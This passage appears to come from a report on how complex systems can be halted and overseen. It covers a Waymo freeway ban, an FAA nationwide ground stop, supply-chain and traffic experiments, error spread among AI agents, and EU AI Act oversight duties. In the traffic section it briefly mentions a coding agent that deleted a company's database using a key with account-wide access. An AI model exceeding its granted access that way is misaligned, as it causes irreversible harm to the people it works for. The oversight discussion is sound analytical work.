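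Congress may override state rules. In February 2026 a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the bill would set national safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and permit cars without steering wheels. An industry group that represents Waymo supports it, and unions oppose it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, but still expected both parties to agree on a law. By June the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had passed another bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, as part of a larger transport package, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

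One national standard would be simpler for companies than fifty state ones. But local emergency services know best how much harm a blocked street does, and they would have even less influence in Washington than they have in Sacramento. Removing steering wheels from the cars would also take away the simplest way to clear a street. In December, emergency crews were able to switch off the automation in two cars and move them by hand.

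### The freeway restriction of November 2026

In November 2026 the DMV used its power to restrict a company without closing it down. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction site on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

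Waymo had already tried to correct this fault. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that its cars had entered construction zones in the spring and that it recalled 3,871 of them in June for a software update. Waymo also temporarily kept them off freeways. It calls the November events "largely isolated incidents" and points out that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV sees a recurring problem that earlier restrictions and corrections did not solve. The DMV's view fits the events better, because three cars were in the same closure five months after a recall for this kind of mistake.

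During the December power cut, the cars stopped where they could usually have continued, but in the November freeway incidents they failed to stop when they should have. Nothing in the record connects the November incidents with Waymo's decision to ask for fewer confirmations. They do show a limit of remote assistance that adding assistants would not remove. If the software does not recognise that a lane is closed, the closure will not trigger a request for help, and a construction worker may be the first person to notice the mistake.

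Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. It could do this without stranding anyone because the cars can take ordinary streets, though more slowly. The restriction has no end date. Waymo must first convince the DMV that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, it is testing them on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

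## The halt of all US departures, November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, held almost all departures in the country for more than four hours because a flood of data had disrupted controllers' radar and radio. Holding departures is the simplest way to stop air traffic, since aircraft already in flight must keep flying until they can land. The halt was the longest nationwide since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026).

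### A flood from two remote sites

In the United States, 22 regional centres control aircraft flying between airports. They receive radar and radio signals from remote sites over a network that a contractor, L3Harris, runs for the FAA. Parts of the network use an old technique called time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed, recurring time slot on a shared line.

According to the FAA's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts hit the network every four to five seconds that Friday afternoon. They disrupted radar feeds and communication with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres, and also affected several facilities that direct traffic near airports. In their first findings, investigators traced the excess traffic to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router, and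 a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

A modern network could easily handle 250 messages a second. These did so much harm partly because they reached old equipment in so many places. The FAA afterwards switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began, and on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast goes to every device on a network instead of to one recipient, which may explain how a radio site in Arkansas could disturb centres across the country. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) points out that L3Harris has not said why the flood spread so far. Perrow would have wanted the network to have a boundary that kept the flood where it began, but L3Harris had to create one by hand.

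### Stopping before anyone knew the cause

Sources differ slightly on when the order was given. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts it at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and describes it as a precaution. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the start of the instability at 3:36 and the order at 3:54. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., so the halt lasted between 4 hours 21 minutes and about 4 hours 45 minutes.

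At 4:16 p.m. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the problem affected all the regional centres, though the FAA later counted 17 affected. Officials had stopped the traffic before they knew how far the problem extended or what had caused it. The great advantage of a halt is that, unlike most interventions, it doesn't require understanding the problem first. The FAA could act as soon as it noticed the problem, and L3Harris could look for the cause while almost no new aircraft entered the system. By contrast, Knight Capital's technicians had no procedure for disconnecting their router, so they searched for the cause while it kept trading.

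The halt did not directly help the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track these aircraft and talk to their crews, and all of them landed safely. Medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA decided case by case about international flights on their way to the United States.

A simple model shows how a halt gradually helps the controllers. Suppose that every flight lasts two hours and that aircraft take off at a steady pace. With 3,500 in the air, 1,750 take off and 1,750 land every hour. Once departures stop, the number in the air after *t* hours is

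*N*(*t*) = 3,500 · (1 − *t*/2)

After ten minutes about 3,200 aircraft are still flying, only 8% fewer than at the start. After an hour, half are still flying. The number of pairs that could come into conflict falls faster, roughly with the square of the number flying, so an hour's halt removes about three quarters of those pairs. In reality some flights last much longer than two hours, so the sky takes longer to empty.

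The first minutes are therefore the most dangerous, because the halt has barely reduced the traffic controllers must handle. If every radar and radio had failed at 3:30, the halt could not have protected aircraft already in the air. Their crews would have followed the procedure for lost radio contact, which generally keeps an aircraft on its last assigned route, and relied on TCAS, which works without ground equipment.

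On 11 September 2001 the FAA went further and ordered aircraft in flight to land at the nearest airport. To give the same order in November 2026, controllers would have had to talk to thousands of crews over failing radios. Letting flights continue to their destinations required less radio communication.

### Why a halt of five hours disrupted three days

Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on 13 November, 9,082 of them at major airlines. The FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause all of these cancellations, but has not said how many resulted from it. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

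Duffy said the FAA was back at "full operations" the next day (Phifer, 2026, *FAA back at "full operations" after Friday outage, Transportation Sec. says*). Air traffic control can be fully restored while airlines are still disrupted, because by then their aircraft and crews are in the wrong cities.

A crew that starts work at 11 a.m. and is due to finish its third flight at 9 p.m. would finish at 1:45 a.m. after a delay of 4 hours 45 minutes. American rules limit pilots' working day, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. If this crew's limit is 13 hours, it has to stop at midnight, and the airline cancels the last flight although the halt ended hours earlier. The aircraft then spends the night in the wrong city, and the first flight of the morning has no aircraft or crew at its departure airport.

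Airports cannot clear the backlog that evening either. If a halt lasts *H* hours and airports can handle a fraction *s* more traffic than usual, clearing every delayed flight takes *H*/*s* hours. With a fifth more capacity, a halt of 4.75 hours would take almost 24 hours of flying to clear. Airlines shorten this by cancelling flights, much as Amazon's engineers emptied a queue to end a self-sustaining overload.

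The timing of the cancellations fits this explanation. ABC News, citing the tracking service FlightAware, reported 3,719 cancellations and 10,218 delays as of 7 p.m., little more than an hour before the halt ended. The FAA's total for cancellations that day is more than three times as high. The two counts may not cover the same flights, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many delayed flights were cancelled late in the evening.

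### Three accounts of one router

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave the first detailed explanation to a House subcommittee on 1 December. An L3Harris technician had tried to install the router in El Dorado on 21 October and failed, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). He came back on 13 November. The main fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and the change set off a cascade of signals on a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as a preliminary root cause.

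In its statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) emphasises a different cause, an incompatibility between two types of router that a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. L3Harris has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change but has not named the company. The FAA traced the start of the flood to routers from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE says that its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it and that nobody has asked HPE for the software change. If nobody has asked HPE, the change presumably concerns the other type of router.

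These accounts can all be true. A technician may have forced a change on a faulty line, and two types of router may then have reacted to each other in a way that neither manufacturer expected. The parties disagree mainly about which of these facts to call the cause, and each emphasises the one it is least to blame for.

Investigators have established that the flood came from the two sites, that work on a router was under way at one of them, and that blocking both sites ended the flood. By 17 November they had also recreated the events at El Dorado, but Amarillo's part remains less clear. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had contributed. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* describes his testimony as an account of the findings so far. He said L3Harris had not watched the network closely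 enough during the upgrade, and that the FAA also had to improve its own monitoring. He had earlier criticised the contractor for being slow to find and contain the problem. That criticism concerns the length of the halt more than its cause, since aircraft stayed on the ground during the search.

The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act". Officials have reported no link to AI, and AI plays no part in the explanations given by the FAA and the companies.

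The FAA attributes the instability to its old network and not to its modernisation. This is only partly convincing, because the flood began while a technician was installing new equipment as part of that modernisation. The old devices could not cope with the flood, which is a reason to replace them, but each replacement could also start another flood. The agency has an interest in stressing the age of its equipment, because the administration was seeking $30 billion for air traffic control days before the halt and raised the request to $50 billion afterwards. L3Harris can fairly point out that it has moved thousands of sites to fibre "largely without service interruption". But in 2009 a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, delayed 820 flights by misconfiguring one router.

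Bedford has taken "full responsibility" as head of the agency. He also told Congress that the system had been broken for 25 years and that this was "all of our fault". Blaming everyone doesn't help establish who should have done what.

### The halts of 2023 and the hidden fault of 1991

In January 2023 the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about an hour and a half because its system for notifying pilots of hazards, such as closed runways, had failed. The system failed because contract workers deleted critical files while synchronising its main database with the backup.

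A halt suited that failure better than the one in November 2026. Pilots read most of these notices before take-off, so aircraft that stayed on the ground did not need the missing information, and those already in the air had most of what they needed. The November failure affected aircraft in flight most, and the halt could help them only by reducing the traffic around them.

In the New York failure of 17 September 1991, nobody ordered a stop at first because nobody knew that anything was wrong. An AT&T telephone switching centre in Manhattan carried many of the lines that air traffic controllers used. That day was hot, and AT&T switched the building from the city's electricity supply to its own generators. The equipment that should have passed this power to the telephone switches shut down, and batteries took over automatically.

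The batteries worked as intended, and calls went through as usual. Alarms indicated the fault, but nobody responded to them for about six hours. Some technicians were away at a course on a new alarm system. When the batteries ran down in the afternoon, controllers lost their lines and the three main New York airports closed.

Six hours of battery power should have been ample time for a repair, but people noticed that the batteries were running only when they were nearly empty. A backup gives people time to act only once they know it is in use. Without batteries, the switches would have failed in the morning, just after the change to the generators. The people who made the change would probably have suspected it at once and could have tried switching back. By the afternoon, there was no sign that the morning's work was the cause, and no reserve was left. Bainbridge had described the same danger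 in automatic control that compensates for a fault until it no longer can.

The remedy is to make the use of a backup as conspicuous as a failure. An alarm should sound when the batteries start to discharge, repeat until somebody responds, and give the time remaining. El Dorado may have lacked a similar warning. A site that still communicates over its backup copper line gives little sign that its fibre line is faulty, though Bedford did not say this was why the technician missed the fault.

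### What makes a whole system stoppable

The halt of 2026 was workable because aircraft on the ground can wait for hours without putting anyone in danger, though passengers miss connections and crews run out of working time. The air traffic system as a whole is safely stopped only when every flight in progress has landed, and some radar and radio must keep working until then. Anyone planning such a stop therefore needs to know how long the system takes to reach a safe state and which parts must keep working in the meantime. A financial exchange reaches a safe state almost as soon as it halts trading, while a robotaxi in a crossing must first get to the kerb.

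It also helped that one body could give the order. FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* cites the agency's legal power to "control the use of the navigable airspace", and on 13 November a single message to all aircraft operators was enough to halt departures. The message went mainly to people on the ground, so it did not depend on the radio frequencies that were failing. If each airline had decided for itself, those that stopped early would have lost money while the others kept launching flights. The FAA can also order partial cuts. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when controllers worked without pay, it made airlines cut a share of their flights at 40 busy airports.

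The drawback of concentrating this power is that one mistaken order would stop every departure in the country. But an unnecessary halt wastes money and time, while people may die if a necessary one comes too late, so it makes sense to let the agency act on incomplete information.

An aircraft waiting to depart stays safe however long it waits, so the FAA can restart traffic in stages. In January 2023 it let Newark and Atlanta resume at about 8:15 a.m. and lifted the rest of the halt shortly before nine, according to SmarterTravel. Restarting in stages limits the rush and tests the repaired system with part of the traffic before the rest returns. In November 2026 the FAA lifted the halt for the whole country at 8:15 p.m., but each aircraft still needed its own clearance to take off, so controllers could space the departures.

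Flights resumed before a final repair, once L3Harris had cut off the two sites and the network was stable. More than two weeks later, L3Harris had asked for the new router software but had not said that the software had arrived. The FAA had paused installing more Juniper routers, and as of 2 December Airways Magazine had found no announcement that installation had resumed.

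## Experiments in which one member changes the whole group

In an experiment, researchers can change how one member of a group behaves and measure what happens to the rest. Investigators can't rerun the halt of November 2026 without the new router, or the Spanish blackout with one more gas plant running, so they have to infer what each component contributed from a single course of events. The groups in the experiments are much smaller and simpler than an electricity grid, and several of the experiments involve no AI.

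### Ordering beer that is already on its way

The beer distribution game is a role-playing exercise that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has used for decades to teach management. Four players run a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to consumers and orders it from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, the players ship what their customer has ordered, if they have it, and decide how much to order. Beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or three at the factory, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs a player 50 cents, and a case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what consumers want.

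Customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there until the end, with no other disturbance to the system.

John Sterman of MIT collected 48 games over four years. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper later published in a journal in 1989, analysed the 11 games with reliable records, which were played by 44 MIT students and business executives. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204.

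| Position | Highest weekly order (cases) | Week of highest order | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 8 | 5 | | | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

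A four-case rise in demand became a 28-case rise in orders by the time it reached the factory. Players generally ran short of beer first, and many then had far too much.

Sterman found the benchmark by simulating four players who follow a simple ordering rule and have only the information real players had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the real players, because he chose the settings that worked best for this particular pattern of demand, which they could not know. But a better rule might cost less than $204. He also left out games with bookkeeping errors, which tended to be the most expensive. The tenfold difference in cost is too large for the choice of benchmark to explain.

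The same rule, with different settings, describes what the players actually did:

order = expected demand + *α* · (target − stock − *β* · beer on order)

Here *α* is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and *β* is the share of the beer on order that he takes into account. The target covers both the stock he wants and the beer he wants on order. Orders cannot be negative. Costs were lowest with both *α* and *β* at 1. Sterman's estimates for the individual players averaged 0.26 for *α* and 0.34 for *β*. Only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of the beer on order into account. Sterman compares the others to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

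A few rounds with invented numbers show the damage. Suppose customers take eight cases a week and eight a week are already arriving. Each player wants 12 cases in stock but has none, and new orders take three weeks to arrive. Both players in the table try to correct the whole shortfall at once, but only one counts the beer on order.

| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on order | Order | Stock, counting beer on order | Order |
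| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The player who ignores the beer he has already ordered but not received orders the missing 12 cases three times, once for each week in which he sees no result. He then orders nothing until week 10. By week 12 he owes his customers four cases and orders 24. His supplier has meanwhile received orders for 20 cases, then eight, then none for five weeks, although the customers bought eight every week. If the supplier mistakes these orders for real demand and also ignores the beer he has on order, the swings in orders grow again at the next stage.

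Correcting more gently would help him. If *x* is the difference between his stock and his target, ignoring the beer on order gives

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *α* · *x*(*t* − 2)

as long as orders stay above zero. The swings die out only if *α* is below 2 · cos 72°, or about 0.62. This is the same kind of ceiling on the strength of a correction as in the model of delay at the beginning. The player who counts the beer on order can correct the whole shortfall at once, because he knows what his earlier corrections will do.

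Two of the real factories were on opposite sides of this line. The factory player in a team called Grizzly corrected 65% of any shortfall each week and ignored the beer already on order. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, the factory's rose from four to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. In a team called Suds, the distributor's orders varied more, reaching 50 cases. But the factory player corrected only 35% of any shortfall and fully counted the beer on order, so the factory's orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's. One careful member can therefore shrink a disturbance that the others have enlarged. But because the factory was at the end of the chain, its player's caution did little for the three players who had already over-ordered.

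Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw customer demand, they typically drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Some refused to believe the actual figures. Someone who mistakes the effects of her own corrections for an outside disturbance will look for better forecasts, but even a perfect forecast does not help a player who forgets what she has ordered.

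Sterman thinks the problem arises because many competitors invest at once and nobody knows how much capacity they have ordered in total, not because companies forget their own orders. Computer programs, however, can fail to account for their own requests, as when a client repeats one that is still in a server's queue. Showing people and programs what is already on its way is the obvious remedy, but it would be incomplete, since the players in the game kept records of their orders and still gave them too little weight.

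### One calm driver among twenty

Most players in the beer game enlarged a disturbance. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a field experiment on traffic jams that tested whether one driver could shrink a disturbance while the others drove as usual.

University employees drove 21 or 22 cars around a circular, single-lane track 260 metres long. They were told to drive as they would in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap to the car ahead. The track had no junctions or lane changes, yet a stop-and-go wave formed in all three runs, after 55 to 161 seconds. Such a wave forms when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and so on until a car almost stops.

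One car could then change how it drove. A person always steered it, but in two of the runs a program controlled its speed, using simple formulas and no machine learning. The program aimed for the average speed of the traffic and slowed the car only when the gap ahead became too small. If the car ahead drives at 9 metres per second for ten seconds and at 6 for the next ten, a driver who copies it passes the swing on to the cars behind. Staying at 7.5 metres per second instead lets the gap grow by 15 metres and then shrink by 15, so the next driver sees a car moving at a steady speed. The gap provides the slack that Perrow found missing in tightly coupled systems.

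| Who controlled the car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars passing per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program with a set speed | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver with a set speed | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Program that estimated the average speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

The figures cover all the cars on the track and compare the best period under control with the period in which the wave first appeared. The middle row is the most relevant to human intervention. A driver with practice but no automation halved the variation in speed among all 21 cars. The only outside information he needed was the average speed of the previous lap, which an observer calculated and gave him. The program did better because it held the speed more precisely.

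Small differences in the controlled car's speed mattered. In the run with the best result, Stern and colleagues tried several set speeds. At 6.5 metres per second the wave weakened, and at 7 and 7.5 it almost disappeared. At 8, less than 2 kilometres per hour faster, it came back because the controlled car was now faster than the traffic, caught up with the car ahead and had to brake. The wave also returned when the driver went back to normal driving, so the control had suppressed the other drivers' tendency to form waves without changing it.

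These percentages are probably on the high side, because the researchers ran each method once and reported its best period. Compared with the minutes before any wave had formed, the results were more mixed. In the run with the self-estimating program, the cars initially used 17.7 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. Fuel use rose to 29 litres in the wave and fell to 20.9 under control, still above its initial level. In the other two runs, at the best set speed, both the program and the trained driver made traffic smoother than it had been before the wave.

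A ring also gives one car unusual influence. On an ordinary road, a calm driver affects only the cars behind her, but on a ring those cars are also ahead of her. Within a lap, her steady driving smooths the traffic in front of her, which makes her next lap easier.

### The same idea on a motorway

In November 2022 many of the same researchers tried the method on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. They used 100 cars and recorded all traffic on a stretch of about four miles with 276 cameras. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system, in which a central program suggested a target speed for each part of the road and a computer in each car determined how to use it. In Weyer's terms, this combines central control with self-organisation.

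The centre was the slower of the two parts. It used purchased traffic data that arrived about three minutes late, and in that time a stop-and-go wave can move backwards by most of a kilometre. The central program therefore had to estimate the current state of the road, partly from speed reports that the 100 cars sent every second. Each car could react at once to the vehicle in front of it but could not detect a jam two kilometres ahead.

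In 97 of the cars, the computer could only change the settings of the manufacturer's cruise control. It could set a speed at most 5 miles per hour above the car's recent speed, or 15 below it. The manufacturer's system still kept the distance to the car ahead, so a bad suggestion from the centre could make a car annoyingly slow but could not make it ignore an obstacle. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had no such limits, because the key it found gave it access to the whole account.

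The most detailed result comes from a single car with a different controller that set the car's acceleration directly. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed the car through a stop-and-go wave during the morning rush hour of 16 November. They compared how much speeds varied among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it with how much they varied among those behind it in the same lane.

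| Cars included behind the controlled car | Variance of speed compared with the cars ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 200 metres | −58% |
| Up to 400 metres | −52% |
| Up to 600 metres | −52% |
| Up to 800 metres | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 metres | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 metres | +5% |

The effect was strong for about 600 metres and then faded as human drivers produced new waves. At one car every 25 to 30 metres, 600 metres of one lane hold 20 to 24 cars, about as many as on the ring. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* also mentions up to 20 surrounding cars. The ring road was therefore a better guide to how many cars one car can affect than its artificial shape would suggest.

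Because each controlled car affects such a short stretch of road, a motorway needs many of them, though they would still be a small share of the traffic. The test stretch was 9.33 kilometres long and had four lanes, so covering it with one car every 600 metres in each lane would take about 62 cars. They would have to stay evenly spaced while other drivers overtook them and moved into the gaps.

The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one car and one wave on one morning, and waves sometimes change on their own. Hayat and colleagues also looked at a lane without a controlled car, where the same wave passed through without weakening, which makes a coincidence less likely. The car was not fully automatic. Its controller could switch itself off, for instance when another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked hard. If traffic was then too slow for the controller to restart,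 the driver was to follow its commands by hand until it could take over again, while a researcher in the passenger seat read them from a computer.

The controller could also have caused trouble itself. It estimated the speed of the traffic partly from the car ahead, which its radar sometimes stopped detecting. If the controller then kept using the last speed it had measured, it might drive too slowly, fall further behind and leave the other car permanently out of range. The researchers had foreseen this feedback, so they made the controller gradually raise its estimate of the gap, which would make the car speed up until the radar detected the car ahead again.

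Even if all 100 cars worked as well as this one, they would only remove the waves. A road with more cars than it can carry stays full however smoothly the cars move. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quotes Benjamin Seibold, one of the organisers, as saying that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but will make driving steadier and save fuel.

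### Bots that occasionally choose at random

The controlled cars helped by being steadier than the people around them, but Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, found a task in which a little unsteadiness helped. They recruited 4,000 people to play an online game in 230 groups. Each player was one point in a network of 20 and chose one of three colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, but each player saw only her neighbours' colours.

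Groups get stuck in this game because sensible individual choices can block a solution. If a player's neighbours already use all three colours, she will clash with at least one of them whatever she picks. One of those neighbours may need to change colour, but a neighbour who has no clash of her own sees no reason to.

In some groups, three of the points were bots, simple programs that normally chose the colour with the fewest clashes. The researchers varied how often a bot chose at random instead, and whether it was central or peripheral in the network. Central bots that made 10% of their choices at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Their random choices occasionally led a neighbour who had settled on a colour too early to change it. They also changed how people with no direct contact with a bot played with one another.

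This evidence is stronger than the ring road's because groups without bots served as a control and there were many more groups than runs on the ring road. But a random change of colour does almost no harm, and the players can undo it at once. A market maker who traded at random one time in ten would lose money, and a pilot who occasionally ignored TCAS could kill people. The result applies best to groups that are stuck and can experiment safely, such as a team of programs looking for a better timetable before anyone uses it.

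### How errors spread among AI agents

Companies increasingly let several AI agents work together, for instance with one writing a program and another testing it. Each agent builds on the others' messages, so a mistake by one may end up in the work of all. Experiments from 2025 measured how much this depends on how the group is organised.

Jen-tse Huang and colleagues' *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) compares how groups of agents perform when working normally and when agents in them are deliberately made unreliable. The study used six existing systems and four kinds of task, including programming and translation. Groups in which one agent directed others, which could also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of their performance. Two other arrangements lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Adding an agent to inspect and correct messages recovered, at best, 96.4%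 of the errors.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of group. When agents worked separately and somebody simply collected their answers, errors were 17.2 times as frequent as with the single agent. When one agent coordinated and checked the work, they were 4.4 times as frequent. The higher rate reflects mistakes that reached the final result because nobody compared the answers, not agents misleading one another, since the separate agents exchanged no messages. Central coordination helped most with tasks that agents could divide into independent parts. When each step depended on the one before, all the groups did worse than the single agent.

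A few stubborn members can also change what a whole group accepts. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them if both chose the same name for something. A common name emerged even though no agent saw the whole population. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Below a certain number, these agents had no lasting effect, but above it the entire population switched, and someone watching only the average would have had little warning. The number differed between AI models and depended on how firmly the old name was established.

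A coordinating agent limits errors in roughly the way air traffic control does, by comparing what the other members are doing. But if the coordinator is wrong, its mistake reaches everybody and carries more authority than an ordinary member's would. And if an inspector runs on the same AI model as the agents it inspects, it may miss the same mistakes they do, in which case 96.4% is too optimistic for mistakes the model makes on its own. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may also be easier to notice.

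The models in these experiments are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but they also work longer between checks and write more persuasively, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. The group's structure will probably still matter even as the exact figures change. None of these three experiments had a person supervise the agents, so they don't show how much a human supervisor would add to an AI inspector.

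### Can a person watch a group of agents in real time?

The first difficulty is the volume of messages. If twenty agents each write one 100-word message a minute, they produce 2,000 words a minute. A person who reads about 250 words a minute would see an eighth of the conversation and have no time left to think about it. An important error may also be invisible in any single message, because it arises only when one agent combines what two others have written.

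In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list the interdependence of agents among the main new challenges. They accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some situations and leave open what should happen then. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A supervisor who sees an eighth of the messages would be in that position if her employer expected her to catch every error.

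The framework distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which a person studies many results over days or weeks and then changes the system. A further layer enforces laws and contracts. For a fast group of agents, this suggests moving much of the human work from checking single messages to designing the group. A person can take as long as needed to decide that agents must report to a coordinator, or that a second model from another company must inspect their work. Such changes take longer than stopping a single error, and they don't help the first people an error affects.

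There is also evidence that real-time control does not require following every member. The driver on the ring road smoothed the driving of twenty others without knowing what any of them intended, and the FAA stopped the nation's departures before it understood the fault. The driver relied on the average speed of a lap and the FAA on the visible failure of radar feeds, and each took an action that worked whatever the cause. Someone supervising agents could similarly watch how often they repeat a task, how much they spend or how many files they change, and pause all of them when a figure leaves its normal range.

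Such figures help reveal when a group is running out of control, but they are less useful for detecting a shared mistake that doesn't disrupt the work. Agents that have all accepted the same false price will finish on time without repeating tasks or overspending. Even when symptoms are visible, reacting to them can make the problem worse. In the beer game, players saw their stocks swing, reacted every week and made the swings larger. A supervisor may do the same if she gives the agents a new instruction before her last one has had time to work.

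A pause is less likely than a new instruction to cause that kind of overcorrection, if the agents' task has a safe stopped state. A pause is also easier to arrange at the point where the group's work affects something outside the group. A supervisor cannot read 2,000 words a minute, but twenty agents may make only three payments or delete one database in a day, and she can check those. If such actions wait for a fixed time before they take effect, as deletions at Railway now do for 48 hours, she can intervene even though she could not have followed the conversation that led to them. This does not work for agents whose every message is already an action, such as those that trade shares or answer customers. For those agents, the person has to set limits beforehand, and a program has to enforce them.

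## Who answers for the outcome: European law and theories of responsibility

Two European laws largely settle who is responsible when an automated system causes harm. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to make human intervention possible before anything goes wrong, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays afterwards. The AI Act regulates systems one at a time, so it is poorly suited to harm that arises from interactions between components.

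### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, such as a grid company or a city, which uses it. The official wording of the oversight duty, in the European Commission's *Article 14* (part of an online edition of the Act), requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

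Under the article, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies, and to interpret its output correctly. This matches what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but it covers only the system she oversees, whereas the operators in the Spanish control room lacked knowledge about other companies' plants.

The overseer must also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. This is the weakest clause, because people who know about a bias still have it. A provider might satisfy the wording with a warning on the screen. Asking the overseer for her own judgement before showing her the system's would probably reduce the bias more, but the article does not require it.

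She must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system. Finally, she must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A provider whose system has no safe stopped state therefore has to create one. But the provider owes all the abilities on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate".

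The list of abilities does not mention time. A provider could give an overseer every ability on it, and she could still be too slow to stop a process that gets out of control in three seconds. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" arguably rules this out, but someone will have to set a time limit in seconds for each kind of system.

Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises deployers' duty under Article 26 as appointing overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, to suspend its use and inform the provider. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight never arises incidentally. If several people share it, somebody has to give each of them a defined task.

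### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

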